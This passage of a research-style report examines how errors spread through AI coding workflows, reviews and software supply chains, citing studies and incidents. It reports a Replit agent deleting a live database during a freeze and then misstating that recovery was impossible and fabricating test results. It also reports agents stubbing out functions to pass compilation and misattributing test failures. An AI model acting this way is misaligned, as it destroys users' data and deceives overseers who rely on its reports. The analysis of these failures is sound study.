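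Information from outside the chain can still expose these problems. If the company used its model and then recorded who actually resigned, it would soon see that the predictions were poor. The shop might learn of its mistake from its customers or its accountant. By then, the company may have acted on the predictions, and the customers will have paid the wrong amount. The judgement calls in the analyst trial might never be exposed this way, because the cooperative could extend the service without ever learning what a different measure would have suggested. An analyst could expose them by running all 16 versions of the analysis and reporting how much the answer varied, which would take fairly little work with an agent.

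Knowing the subject helps once there are signs of trouble. In Anthropic's analysis, for example, experts rescued difficult coding sessions more often than non-experts did. The 11 participants with label leakage had no such signs, and their work appeared to have gone well.

### The missing experiment

A direct test of carry-over would need a planted error, a human overseer and a record of what happened afterwards. Several studies have some of these elements, but none has all three.

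| Study | Was there a known error? | Did a person oversee the work? | Did anyone follow the effect on later steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's dangerous-command test | Yes, planted | Yes | No |
| Herdağdelen and colleagues | No, both options were defensible | Yes | Yes |
| Ma and colleagues, main task | Yes, but the agent introduced it | Yes | Partly, within 30 minutes |
| Ma and colleagues, review without AI | Yes, planted | Yes | No |
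| Sinha and colleagues | Yes, planted | No | Yes |

Researchers could adapt the analyst trial by randomly giving half of the analysts a sound suggestion at an early step and the other half a wrong one, then tracking who found the mistake. All of them would later meet the same unrelated error. If those given the wrong suggestion caught that error less often, the first mistake would have weakened their checking as well as spoiling the work that depended on it.

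Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose people normally catch 60% of the later errors, but only 45% after accepting the early one. If everyone given the wrong suggestion accepted it, each group would need about 170 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only 60% accepted it, the difference between the groups would shrink from 15 points to nine, and each group would need about 475. The experiment would then require roughly 950 professionals for an hour or more each, compared with 50 in the analyst trial and 20 in the study by Ma and colleagues.

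## Do tests and code review catch what a developer let through?

Tests and code review catch some of what a developer lets through, but they work poorly when they are based on the same misunderstanding as the code. Mistakes should be relatively easy to recover from in software, because developers can easily run a program as often as they like, whereas a doctor can't try two diagnoses on the same patient.

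Suppose the online shop had used all the checks that most software teams use. After the agent wrote and tested the discount code, the developer would have opened a pull request, a proposed change that waits for review. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, would have read it and merged it into the main code, and later changes would have built on it. At each stage, someone could have discovered the wrong assumption about tax.

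The plan comes first, and people have the most say there. In Anthropic's analysis of coding sessions, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. But a developer can only reject what the agent writes in the plan, so they can't reject a decision about tax if the plan doesn't mention it.

Running the code reveals errors that stop it from working. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, classified the faults that coding agents left for later work in Python projects. In 26% of cases, a name was missing or pieces of code didn't fit together, which usually stops a program when it reaches the fault. In 38%, the code ran but gave wrong results. In most of the others, the agent had made no usable change.

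### Tests written by the same agent

Tests can expose code that runs but gives wrong results. The online shop's tests didn't, because they relied on the same wrong assumption as the code. A second agent can write the tests instead, but *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that this helps less if the second agent reads the first agent's code or reasoning and picks up the same misreading.

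*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) measured how well AI-written tests work. Four models wrote tests from a specification alone. The researchers ran these tests on correct human-written code and on wrong code for the same request.

| Model that wrote the tests | Wrong code that failed the tests | Test sets that correct code didn't pass |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 13% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 | 51% | 70% |
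| Kimi K3 | 69% | 65% |
| GLM-5.2 | 84% | 58% |

For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, correct code did worse on the tests than wrong code. This could happen if the tests and the wrong code share a misreading, because the wrong code would then pass and correct code would fail. The wrong code came from only 7 to 20 projects per model, so the first column is imprecise (the range for Fable 5 is 1% to 29%). Some test sets also didn't run, which may account for part of the second column.

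Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FeatureArc*, had ten coding agents build 73 software features in two to ten stages each, and checked every stage with tests the agents never saw. The agents used recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In 74% of stages, the agent finished with its own tests passing, but only 53% of those stages passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour. When the agent finished with its own tests failing, 45% of stages still passed the hidden tests, so the agent's own tests only weakly predicted the hidden results. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failing test, the agent attributed the failure to an unrelated or older problem, but it had checked this by running the same test on the earlier code in only 23 of them.

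Missing requirements explain only some of these results. Wang and colleagues examined 60 stages in which the agent's tests covered every stated requirement and passed, but the hidden tests failed. The expected behaviour was explicit in a specification in 34 of them, followed from the specifications in another 12, and depended on the existing code in the remaining 14. The benchmark doesn't include the harder case in which the requirement appears nowhere. If the shop's staff know that stored prices exclude tax but nobody has written it down, an agent has no reason to test for it.

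Tests written by people have gaps too. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) cites research on mature test suites in which the share of code the tests ran was up to 51 percentage points higher than the share they checked. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) started from the hypothesis that agents' tests check results less strictly than people's but found no large difference, though it compared only 20 test files from each group. The main weakness of an agent's tests may therefore be that they come from the same source as the code. One remedy is to recreate particular failures deliberately and confirm that the matching tests catch them, as the operator did in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*.

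### What a reviewer adds

A reviewer can notice problems that nobody thought to test for. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes for METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Nearly all of these changes had passed automated tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. METR didn't tell them which changes were AI-written.

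The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, though their own projects had once accepted all of them, so a rejection doesn't prove that a change was wrong. After adjusting for that rate, METR estimates that the maintainers would have turned down about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some rejections were about style, but others were of changes that didn't solve the problem or broke other code, so review did find errors that the tests had missed.

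The review conditions were unusual. The maintainers could earn a bonus for good reviews but couldn't run the projects' normal automated checks, and the agents couldn't respond to comments. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025. METR had no list of the errors in each change, so the result doesn't show what share of them the maintainers caught.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that tests from old pull requests may reject valid solutions because the tests were written to check one particular change.

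Ordinary code reviews leave plenty of data. *AIDev* (2026) is a public collection of 932,791 pull requests by coding agents. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 11,048 completed agent pull requests from popular projects and found that maintainers had merged 61%. About 11% had no comments from a human.

*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarizes research finding that agents' pull requests often fail because reviewers abandon them or because they duplicate other work, and that most rejected ones close without a comment on any specific line. The other 39% therefore can't be assumed to be errors that reviewers caught.

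*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agents' pull requests merged with no visible review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, slightly below the 14% for pull requests by humans. But *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) acknowledges that someone may read a change carefully and approve it without a comment, and a comment doesn't prove careful reading. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a study of 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code, reports rising approval, which could mean less scrutiny or better code.

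*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that mandatory human review of agents' code now gives only an appearance of assurance, and that agents should do the reviewing. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites a finding that automated review has already overtaken human review in projects that use coding agents. But an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the agent that wrote the code. These studies of pull requests can't settle the argument because they don't record how many merged changes were wrong.

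A pull request mainly shows the lines that changed, so a reviewer at the online shop would have seen discount code that looked sensible. The evidence that stored prices exclude tax would have been elsewhere in the project.

### When agents build on their own mistakes

After a merge, later work can expose an error or build on it. Pan and colleagues tested directly which happens, using 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. Agents made the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from the code the same agent had written for the earlier changes. Five coding systems, each with two models, produced 1,996 pairs of attempts.

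Agents solved about 46% of the later tasks when they started from the developers' code and about 40% when they started from their own. The gap grew from 4 percentage points at the second task to 7 at the third. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because at the first task, where both versions started from identical code, the difference was only about 2 points and in the other direction. The table separates cases where the agent's earlier work was faulty from those where it was sound.

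| Agent's own earlier code | Pairs | Change in new tasks solved | New task solved and all earlier tests passing (developers' code → agent's code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 points | 24% → 2% |
| Passed earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 points (could be chance) | 54% → 57% |
| All | 1,996 | −5.6 points | 34% → 20% |

The fall from 24% to 2% is partly due to how the score is defined, since an old error that nobody fixes counts against every later task. The 7.6-point drop counts only the new task, so it measures carry-over. In one project, an agent carried faulty logic from its first change into the next task and failed both, though it solved the second when it started from the developers' code.

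No person approved anything in this experiment, and the agents never learned that they had failed the hidden tests. The result therefore describes what happens when an overseer accepts everything. It doesn't measure how much an accepted error weakens a person's later checking.

*FeatureArc* found a steeper decline. Agents passed 63% of first stages but completed only 28.5% of whole features. Most of that drop occurred because each additional stage was another chance to fail. When agents had passed every earlier stage, they passed the next one 70% of the time, and this rate showed no downward trend over the stages. Features averaged 3.6 stages, so at these rates alone agents would complete about a quarter of them.

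Agents did worse after a failed stage, which suggests that defects carry over. They passed the hidden tests of a stage's new behaviour 70% of the time when they had passed the previous stage and 23% when they had failed it. Hard features could explain some of this gap, because they cause failures at both stages. But when Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same feature, the rates were still 73% and 29%. Differences in ability between agents could explain part of the remaining gap, although every agent did worse after its own failures. Three AI models that read the records attributed 73% of later failures at least partly to an inherited defect, and their judgements matched human judgement in all 90 stages checked.

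Of the 525 runs in which at least one stage failed, only 14 (2.7%) ended with a working feature, far worse than the 10% chance of recovery at every step in the earlier arithmetic. In 95% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. It noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them. This suggests that agents find it harder to detect their old errors than to fix them, although the errors they noticed may have been unusually easy to fix. A user could tell the agent which stages had failed, but the experiment didn't include one.

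### Does untidy code slow later work?

Code can pass every test and still be hard to change. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) looks for this problem by comparing 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, to 1,380 similar projects that didn't. Most of the 806 adopted it between August 2024 and March 2025.

In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as the comparison predicted, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from automated code analysis rose by 30% and complexity (a measure of how hard code is to follow) rose by 42%, and both stayed high.

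He and colleagues then estimated that higher complexity and more warnings reduced the amount of code a project added the following month. Their coefficients imply that a 42% rise in complexity would cut new code by about 22%. If the estimate is right, this is carry-over in real projects with human developers. But the effect is too small to explain why the gain in speed disappeared, because complexity would have to rise about threefold, or warnings about fivefold, to cancel the benefit of Cursor. He and colleagues think many developers may have become frustrated and stopped using Cursor.

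This is weak evidence about trust errors. Much of the rise in warnings came from having more code, and complexity rose by only about 9% after adjusting for that growth. Neither measure counts errors, so the study is about the effects of accepting untidy code rather than wrong code. Lines added are also a crude measure of progress, since a team that spent a month simplifying its code would appear to have slowed down.

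Agents that extend their own programs make them messier too. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 36 problems, each of which required a program and then several extensions. No agent passed every test for any problem. In 77% of runs, a growing share of the program's complexity ended up in functions that were already complicated. The same happened in 53% of 473 human-written projects, but the comparison is loose because most of those projects were already established, while the agents started from scratch. One agent's main function grew from 38 lines to 240.

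Orlanski and colleagues also instructed some agents to avoid bloated code. These agents' programs started out tidier, but mostly deteriorated at about the same rate as the others and were no more correct. With GPT 5.5, the share of complexity in complicated functions fell from 49% to 21%, but the share of steps at which the program passed every test also fell, from 15% to 9%.

Pan and colleagues similarly found that code that passed all earlier tests was as good a starting point for an agent as the developers' own code. So for agents, undetected faults seem to do more damage than untidiness. But half of those projects had fewer than about 1,750 lines, and each sequence had only three changes. Poor structure may take longer to cause problems, or may cause more problems for human readers than for agents.

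### A database deleted during a freeze

Tests and reviews can catch errors only in the work that goes through them. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the software company Replit. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) dates his first post about it to 12 July. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that by the end of the eighth day he had complained of unauthorized changes, overwritten code and invented data, but was still positive about the tool.

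SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reports that Lemkin had told the agent to freeze all changes and to show him any proposed change before making it. On the ninth day, he found that the agent had deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025).

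Lemkin never approved the deletion, but the agent could still change live data after several days of warning signs. The freeze and the rule about showing changes were only instructions, so nothing stopped the agent from ignoring them. A database account without permission to delete would have blocked the command, and a separate copy of the data for development would have limited the damage. An approval prompt might also have helped, if Lemkin had read it. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that some engineers still check each command by hand when an agent works on live systems.

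The clearest trust error came after the deletion. The agent told Lemkin that it couldn't undo the damage, and he seems to have believed it, although Replit's documentation described a way to restore earlier versions, including the database (The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* quotes the passage). Lemkin was relying on the agent for information about its own mistakes, and AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page reports that it had also fabricated test results.

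### Half a million lines in eleven days

Agents can also finish very long chains successfully when the checks are independent of the agents. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how the creator of Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, used Claude to translate 535,496 lines of its code from the programming language Zig to Rust. The translation took 11 days in May 2026. At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, far more than anyone could read. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun.

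The agents made many mistakes, and the project succeeded because other checks exposed them. The Rust compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run, reported about 16,000 errors. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, some agents replaced the functions that caused errors with empty ones that compiled but did nothing. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject workarounds that needed a long justification, and the problem stopped within hours.

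At least two separate instances of Claude reviewed each change. They saw only the changed code, not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume the code was wrong. They found memory errors in code that compiled and looked plausible.

Bun's existing tests then checked the behaviour of the whole program. They contain about a million checks and are written in a third language, so they worked on both the old and new versions. In the first full run, 972 test files failed. Two days later, 23 failed, and on 14 May every test passed on all six types of computer that Bun supports.

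Claude Code has used the new version since 17 June, and Sumner writes that "barely anyone noticed". Willison found evidence of the new version in his own copy. The translation could still contain serious errors, since the old version passed the same tests and kept producing memory bugs. Sumner wanted to move to a language whose compiler rules out many of those bugs.

A translation is also unusually easy to check, because the old program defines the right behaviour. The online shop's discount was new, so the developer had nothing to compare it with. If the agent had been translating an existing discount system, the tax mistake would have shown up the first time anyone compared the old prices with the new ones.

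## What do software supply-chain incidents show about inherited trust?

Supply-chain incidents show that one bad decision can affect thousands of people who never looked at the code, because each assumed someone else had. They don't show how often ordinary mistakes spread this way, since most well-documented cases involve deliberate attackers.

A team's tests and reviews mostly cover the code it writes, but a typical program also contains a lot of other people's code. Suppose the online shop's discount feature uses a package (published code that anyone can download and reuse) to calculate tax. That package relies on other packages, which rely on others. These packages, and the people and computers that produce and deliver them, make up the program's software supply chain. The developer chose only the first package. For the rest, she inherits strangers' decisions about whose contributions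 to accept, which other packages to use and who may publish a new version.

These networks are large. *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security* (Cox, 2025) gives the example of kubelet, a fairly small program for managing servers, which depends on 1,581 packages from 137 separately published modules. If each module had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of letting in a serious flaw in a given year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one flaw that year would be about 13%. Risk accumulates here too, but the person who bears it makes almost none of the decisions.

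### Clean source code, doctored tools

Even a developer who read all of this code couldn't be sure that it was safe. People write programs as source code, and a program called a compiler translates it into a form the computer can run. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984), a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a doctored compiler that added a secret way in whenever it translated the Unix login program. It also passed this alteration on to new versions of itself. The source code of both programs could then be clean, so reading it wouldn't reveal the secret way in.

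Thompson's moral was that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". Taken literally, this would rule out almost all use of computers, and Cox observes that people now trust strangers' code all the time, whether or not they should. Several people can partly guard against tampering by compiling the same source code separately and checking that the resulting programs are identical. Tampering on any one machine would make its program differ from the others. The programs would still match if everyone had used the same doctored compiler, so they also need to use different tools.

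Thompson's argument implies that an overseer can learn only so much by reading an agent's work. If the developer at the online shop had studied every line of the discount code, she would have learned more about those lines but nothing about the packages they call or the tools that process them. Thompson suggested that it may be more important to trust the people who wrote the software. In the xz case, forty years later, someone earned that trust in order to abuse it.

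### How a stranger came to control xz

Lasse Collin started xz, a free tool for compressing files, in 2005 and maintained it. Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) records that someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless improvement in October 2021. Tan sent more, and Collin accepted them. In 2022, other correspondents, probably fake identities, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to hand over the project. Collin replied that health problems limited what he could do and that xz was an unpaid hobby. By June he was calling Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

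Tan published their first official release of xz in March 2023. That month, Tan also arranged to receive the reports about xz from Google's automated bug-finding service. In February 2024, Tan released a version with a backdoor, a hidden way to take control of other people's computers.

The target was OpenSSH, which people use to log in to remote machines. OpenSSH's developers are careful about which packages they rely on, and they hadn't chosen xz. But several versions of Linux, including the widely used Debian, had modified OpenSSH in a way that indirectly brought in xz. Debian added Tan's release to its development edition within two days. Someone running a Debian server could therefore depend on Tan's honesty without having heard of xz.

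Most of these decisions were reasonable at the time, because Tan's contributions were useful and Collin needed help. But the contributions were evidence of Tan's skill, not of Tan's intentions, which were the real danger. People came to trust Tan through small changes that anyone could read, then extended that trust to whole releases that hardly anyone examined. Studies of AI users offer only indirect evidence that trust spreads from one stage of work to another, but here it plainly did.

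The valid digital signature on Tan's releases didn't help, because a signature identifies the publisher but doesn't show whether the release is safe. Reading the project's public source code wouldn't have been enough either, because part of the harmful code was only in the files prepared for release.

In early March, one automated check, which looks for memory errors, began to report problems in the new version. But people expected Tan to explain them, and Tan published a supposed fix. Jason Lemkin similarly relied on Replit's agent to tell him whether he could restore the database it had deleted.

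Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on database software, discovered the backdoor. According to his comment in *A backdoor in xz* (2024), he was measuring software performance and wanted little else running on his machine when he saw that failed login attempts were using a surprising amount of processing power. He traced this to xz and then remembered an odd warning from an automated test a few weeks earlier. He wrote that the discovery "really required a lot of coincidences", a less direct route than people describe when they say, as they often do, that he noticed a slow login.

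Freund reported publicly that a failed login took 0.8 seconds with the backdoor and 0.3 seconds without it (*backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, 2024). He published the report on 29 March, less than five weeks after the backdoored version was released. Distributions that had adopted that version by then had mostly done so in pre-release editions. Recovery worked, but it depended on someone outside the project who had no duty to check xz. Cox wonders whether the world was extremely lucky to find the first major attack of this kind so quickly, or whether "perhaps we have missed others".

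### Three incidents with AI in the chain

Nx is a set of tools for managing large software projects, installed about six million times a week. On 26 August 2025, attackers published versions of Nx that collected sensitive data from users' computers. Strumpflohner writes in *S1ngularity*, Nx's own account of the attack, that the project had regular security audits and required at least one responsible person to approve every change. Users who knew this could reasonably think that someone had checked each release.

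The attackers got in through a weakness introduced five days earlier by a change to the project's automated procedures. The consultancy Xebia found that the change was labelled as generated by Claude Code, and concluded that no one involved had known it was dangerous. Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware* (2025) says more cautiously that the code is "estimated" to be Claude Code's work. If Claude Code did write it, this was a case of over-trust. But other incidents from those years suggest that people often write unsafe procedures like this one without AI.

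Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* gives a timeline in which a security researcher publicly warned of the flaw before the attack, about six hours after Nx introduced it. The team tried to undo the change the next afternoon, but the flawed version remained accessible. Once the attack began, users raised the alarm within about two hours. The harmful versions lacked the usual record of where they had been built, and its absence helped Nx work out what had happened. That record could have served as a check from the start, but the package installation system didn't require one.

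The harmful versions were available for about four hours. At six million installs a week, an average four-hour period would include roughly 140,000 installs. Many of those would have used older versions, so that figure is closer to an upper limit than an estimate of the number of victims.

Cline, which makes a coding agent, made a similar mistake when fixing a security weakness in February 2026. Willison (2026) traces the weakness to an AI tool that sorted incoming bug reports and had more influence over the release process than it should have. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), someone reported the problem on 1 January, but the company didn't act until 9 February and then cancelled the wrong publishing credential. Eight days later, an outsider used the credential that still worked to publish an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line program.

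Users relied on Cline to control who could publish, and Cline assumed its own repair had succeeded. Testing whether the old credential still worked would have exposed the mistake. The consequences were mild because the release's only change was to install OpenClaw, legitimate software that users hadn't asked for. Cline replaced the release after about eight hours, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that Cline's code editor extensions weren't affected.

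LiteLLM is a package that lets programs use AI models from many companies. Attackers published two harmful versions of it on 24 March 2026. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the compromise probably came through Trivy, a security scanner the project used. A tool meant to protect LiteLLM may therefore have let the attackers in, which is close to Thompson's point about trusted tools.

The attackers bypassed the official release process, and LiteLLM found nothing harmful in its public source code, so even a perfect review of that code would have missed the attack. Some users at risk had never chosen LiteLLM; another package, such as a framework for building AI agents, had installed it for them. Customers who used the company's official packaged version were not affected, because it specified exact versions of the packages it needed instead of automatically taking the newest.

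A bug in the attackers' code exposed them by crashing people's machines. Trend Micro writes that otherwise "we would not have noticed". FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* describes how that company became the first to report the harmful release to PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. LiteLLM says the harmful versions were available for about 40 minutes, but NHS Digital, which supports the health service in England, says three hours in its alert.

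| Case | What people relied on | Who they thought was checking | What exposed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| xz | Review of contributions and releases | The maintainers, one of whom was the attacker | An outside engineer investigating odd processor use |
| Nx | Approval of every change | The project's code owners | A researcher's warning, then reports from users |
| Cline | Control over who could publish | Cline's own staff | An outside report, 47 days before the unauthorized release |
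| LiteLLM | A security scan and an official release process | The scanner and the maintainers | A bug in the harmful code |

Only the Nx case appears to include a person accepting a wrong AI output. Cline gave an AI tool too much access, and LiteLLM was an AI product that suffered a fairly conventional attack. Nx and Cline offer a stronger lesson about recovery, because in both cases someone found the weakness before attackers used it, but the repair was incomplete. In *FeatureArc*, by contrast, coding agents mostly failed to notice their errors.

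### Packages that don't exist

AI systems can also create a supply-chain risk by recommending packages they made up. Normally the developer discovers the mistake when the installation fails. But if someone has published a package under the invented name, the installation works, and the developer has trusted code from a stranger whom nobody chose.

The best-known measurement of how often language models invent package names is *We Have a Package for You!* (2025) by Spracklen and colleagues, who generated 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code with 16 models. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for openly available models. The researchers then took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name reappeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%.

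Many of these errors recur, so they aren't random. Developers who ask similar questions may all get the same false name, and one who asks twice may wrongly take the repeated answer as confirmation. But the 43% applies only to prompts that had already gone wrong once, so it isn't the chance that any given request will produce a repeatable error.

Newer results don't show a clear improvement, though they cover different models. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them very small, and found that 24.7% of the Python packages they named were invented. One small model produced a large share of the output, and almost half of its packages were invented. The overall rate would have been 32.3% if the researchers had also counted Python's built-in modules, which don't need installing, as invented. Letting the models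 look up relevant information before answering cut the rate to 11.5%.

Larger models can fail when the user supplies the false name. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a user in a hurry asked how to use a package that didn't exist, and 16 of 17 models answered as if it did. DeepSeek-V3.2 provided installation instructions, examples and a security tip. MiniMax-M3, which had the study's lowest overall rate of invention, described another fictitious package as a Microsoft product, so a developer who trusts Microsoft would have less reason to look it up. These prompts test whether a model corrects its user, so the results shouldn't be compared with the rates at which models invent names on their own.

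None of these figures measures the rate of trust errors, because no person decided whether to install anything. Some developers would check the name, and some coding agents would see the installation fail and choose another package. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) notes that earlier studies found large differences by model, size and programming language, so a single rate would be misleading.

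### What the attacks leave out

We can infer little from the xz case about how long a typical error would survive, because the attack was deliberate. Tan waited more than two years, hid the harmful code and explained away a warning. An accidental error, such as a wrong assumption about sales tax, isn't designed to avoid discovery. Attackers also look for the weakest point in a supply chain, while accidental errors can occur anywhere in it.

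In many incidents, nobody approved any bad code. Valsorda's *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* (2025) lists 18 cases. Five began when someone tricked a maintainer into giving away login details, and between two and five began with stolen or exposed credentials. Five, including Nx, involved unsafe automated procedures. Only two or three began when a maintainer handed control to an attacker, as Collin did with xz. Those few are the closest parallel to an overseer who gradually gives an agent more freedom, although the trusted party in them was a person carrying out a plan.

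These 18 are also only the cases Valsorda could find. They exclude undiscovered attacks and most of those that maintainers quietly rejected. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the UK AI Security Institute's August 2026 incident report on a case in which a human maintainer refused an AI agent's harmful contribution. To estimate a rate, researchers would need to audit a random sample of package updates and count how many bad ones maintainers had accepted and how many they had rejected.

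Innocent mistakes spread through the same channels. In 2014, researchers found Heartbleed, a simple coding error in OpenSSL that could reveal a server's secret keys. Many websites used OpenSSL to encrypt their connections. Cox reports that billions of dollars of commerce relied on it, while the project had one full-time developer and about $2,000 a year in donations. Researchers estimated that an audit costing around $100,000 would have caught the error. Most of the companies that used OpenSSL were relying on the same few volunteers, though it may have looked as if thousands of companies were checking the code separately.

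## Does a second reviewer catch what the first one missed?

A second reviewer often catches far fewer additional errors than you would expect from multiplying the two reviewers' miss rates, and in some studies catches none. Second reviews work best when the second reviewer has different strengths from the first or looks at different evidence.

If three reviewers each miss 20% of errors and judge independently, all three miss the same error 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. In the 20-step example, having all three check every step would cut the chance of at least one slip from 18% to less than 1%.

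Engineers who assess nuclear power plants have long doubted that people err independently. In 1983, Swain and Guttmann published five formulas for this in Sandia National Labs' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. The formulas give a reviewer a higher chance of missing an error after someone else has missed it than when judging independently. Yang and Park (2026) list the formulas in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*.

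| Dependence | Chance that the next reviewer also misses | If N is 20% | All three reviewers miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 20% | 0.8% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 24% | 1.2% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 31% | 2.0% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 60% | 7.2% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 20% |

The last column assumes that the third reviewer depends on the second as much as the second depends on the first. Under high dependence, three reviewers let through nine times as many errors as three independent reviewers would, and it would take eight of them to get below 0.8%. More careful reviewers wouldn't help much. Someone who would miss only 1% of errors when reviewing independently would still miss just over half of the errors the previous reviewer missed.

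All five formulas have the form a + (1 − a)N, where a is the degree of dependence: 5% for low dependence, about 14% for moderate and 50% for high. Yang and Park point out that Swain and Guttmann documented no basis for these values and recommended revising them as data became available, yet engineers have used them unchanged for over forty years. Yang and Park made a first attempt to measure a by having students start up a simulated nuclear reactor. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from 20% to 100%. But each estimate is based on only one or two students who failed at both actions, and the students were operating a plant, not reviewing anyone's work. The 7.2% therefore illustrates how much dependence could matter, but it is not a prediction.

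Extra reviewers also reject more good work. If each of three independent reviewers wrongly rejects 5% of correct outputs and any of them can block an output, together they block 14% of the correct ones.

### Why reviewers miss the same errors

Some errors are hard for everyone to catch. Suppose half of all errors are so obvious that nobody misses them, and each reviewer misses 40% of the rest. Each reviewer still misses 20% of errors overall, but 3.2% of errors get past all three, instead of the 0.8% expected if all errors were equally hard to catch. This happens even if no reviewer knows what the others decided.

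Reviewers may also rely on the same evidence. If the online shop had asked three people to approve the discount based only on the agent's half-page summary, none of them could have found the tax assumption there, however careful or expert they were. The second and third reviewers would have added no protection against this error. An AI summary can easily have this effect because it is the quickest thing to read and everyone receives the same version.

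A reviewer who knows that someone has already approved the work has good reason to expect few errors. If an agent is wrong 5% of the time and the first reviewer stops 80% of its errors, only about 1% of the outputs that reach the second reviewer are wrong. People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, as in the experiments with mammograms, so a good first reviewer could make the second one less effective.

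People may also put in less effort because they share responsibility for the result, which psychologists call social loafing. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which two people checked chemical products one after the other. The second person checked less often over time when they could see that the first made hardly any mistakes. They also missed more of the remaining defects than people who worked alone.

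### Pairs of people, and a person with a robot

Cymek and colleagues then replaced the first reviewer with a robot. They asked 42 students to look for defects in 320 images of circuit boards. Half worked alone. The other half received boards with the defects already marked, supposedly by a robot arm but actually by the researchers. The marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the session and then left out five defects.

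Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, and students working with the robot found 3.3. The evidence for this difference is moderate, since it would fall just short of the usual significance threshold in a two-sided test. Both groups spent about the same time on each board and examined about the same area. Cymek and colleagues suggest that students working with the robot looked at the defects without fully taking them in. If so, a record of how long a reviewer spent on a change, or how much of it she scrolled through, might not show that her attention had lapsed.

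The robot and student together still did far better than a student alone. The robot missed five of the 96 defects in the session, and the students missed about a third of those. Fewer than 2% of defects therefore got past both, provided the students left the correct marks in place. Students working alone missed about 20%. Had the students with the robot stayed as alert as those without it, about 0.8% would have got past both.

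Having a human partner made no measurable difference in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's second cockpit experiment, reported in *Automation bias and errors* (2000). Of the 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch the instruments and did multiplication problems.

Pairs and individuals were about equally likely to miss events that the computerized aid hadn't announced and to follow its wrong instructions. If two people had each missed events independently at the overall rate of 31%, the pairs would have missed only about 10%, a difference an experiment of this size should have detected. The co-pilots weren't full second reviewers, though, because they had sums to do and could correct a mistake only by persuading the pilot.

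Skitka also varied the instructions. Telling crews that they must verify the aid's advice didn't reliably help, nor did adding the word "Verify" to each message. Crews briefed about automation bias followed 43% of the aid's wrong instructions, compared with 64% after ordinary training, but the briefing didn't reduce the number of unannounced events they missed.

Hospitals have relied on two-person checks for decades. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The rules required a second nurse to check 3,563 of these doses, and the nurses nearly always complied. But 92.5% of the doses that required a check received what researchers call a primed check, in which the first nurse shares information that could influence the second. Only 36 (1%) received an independent check.

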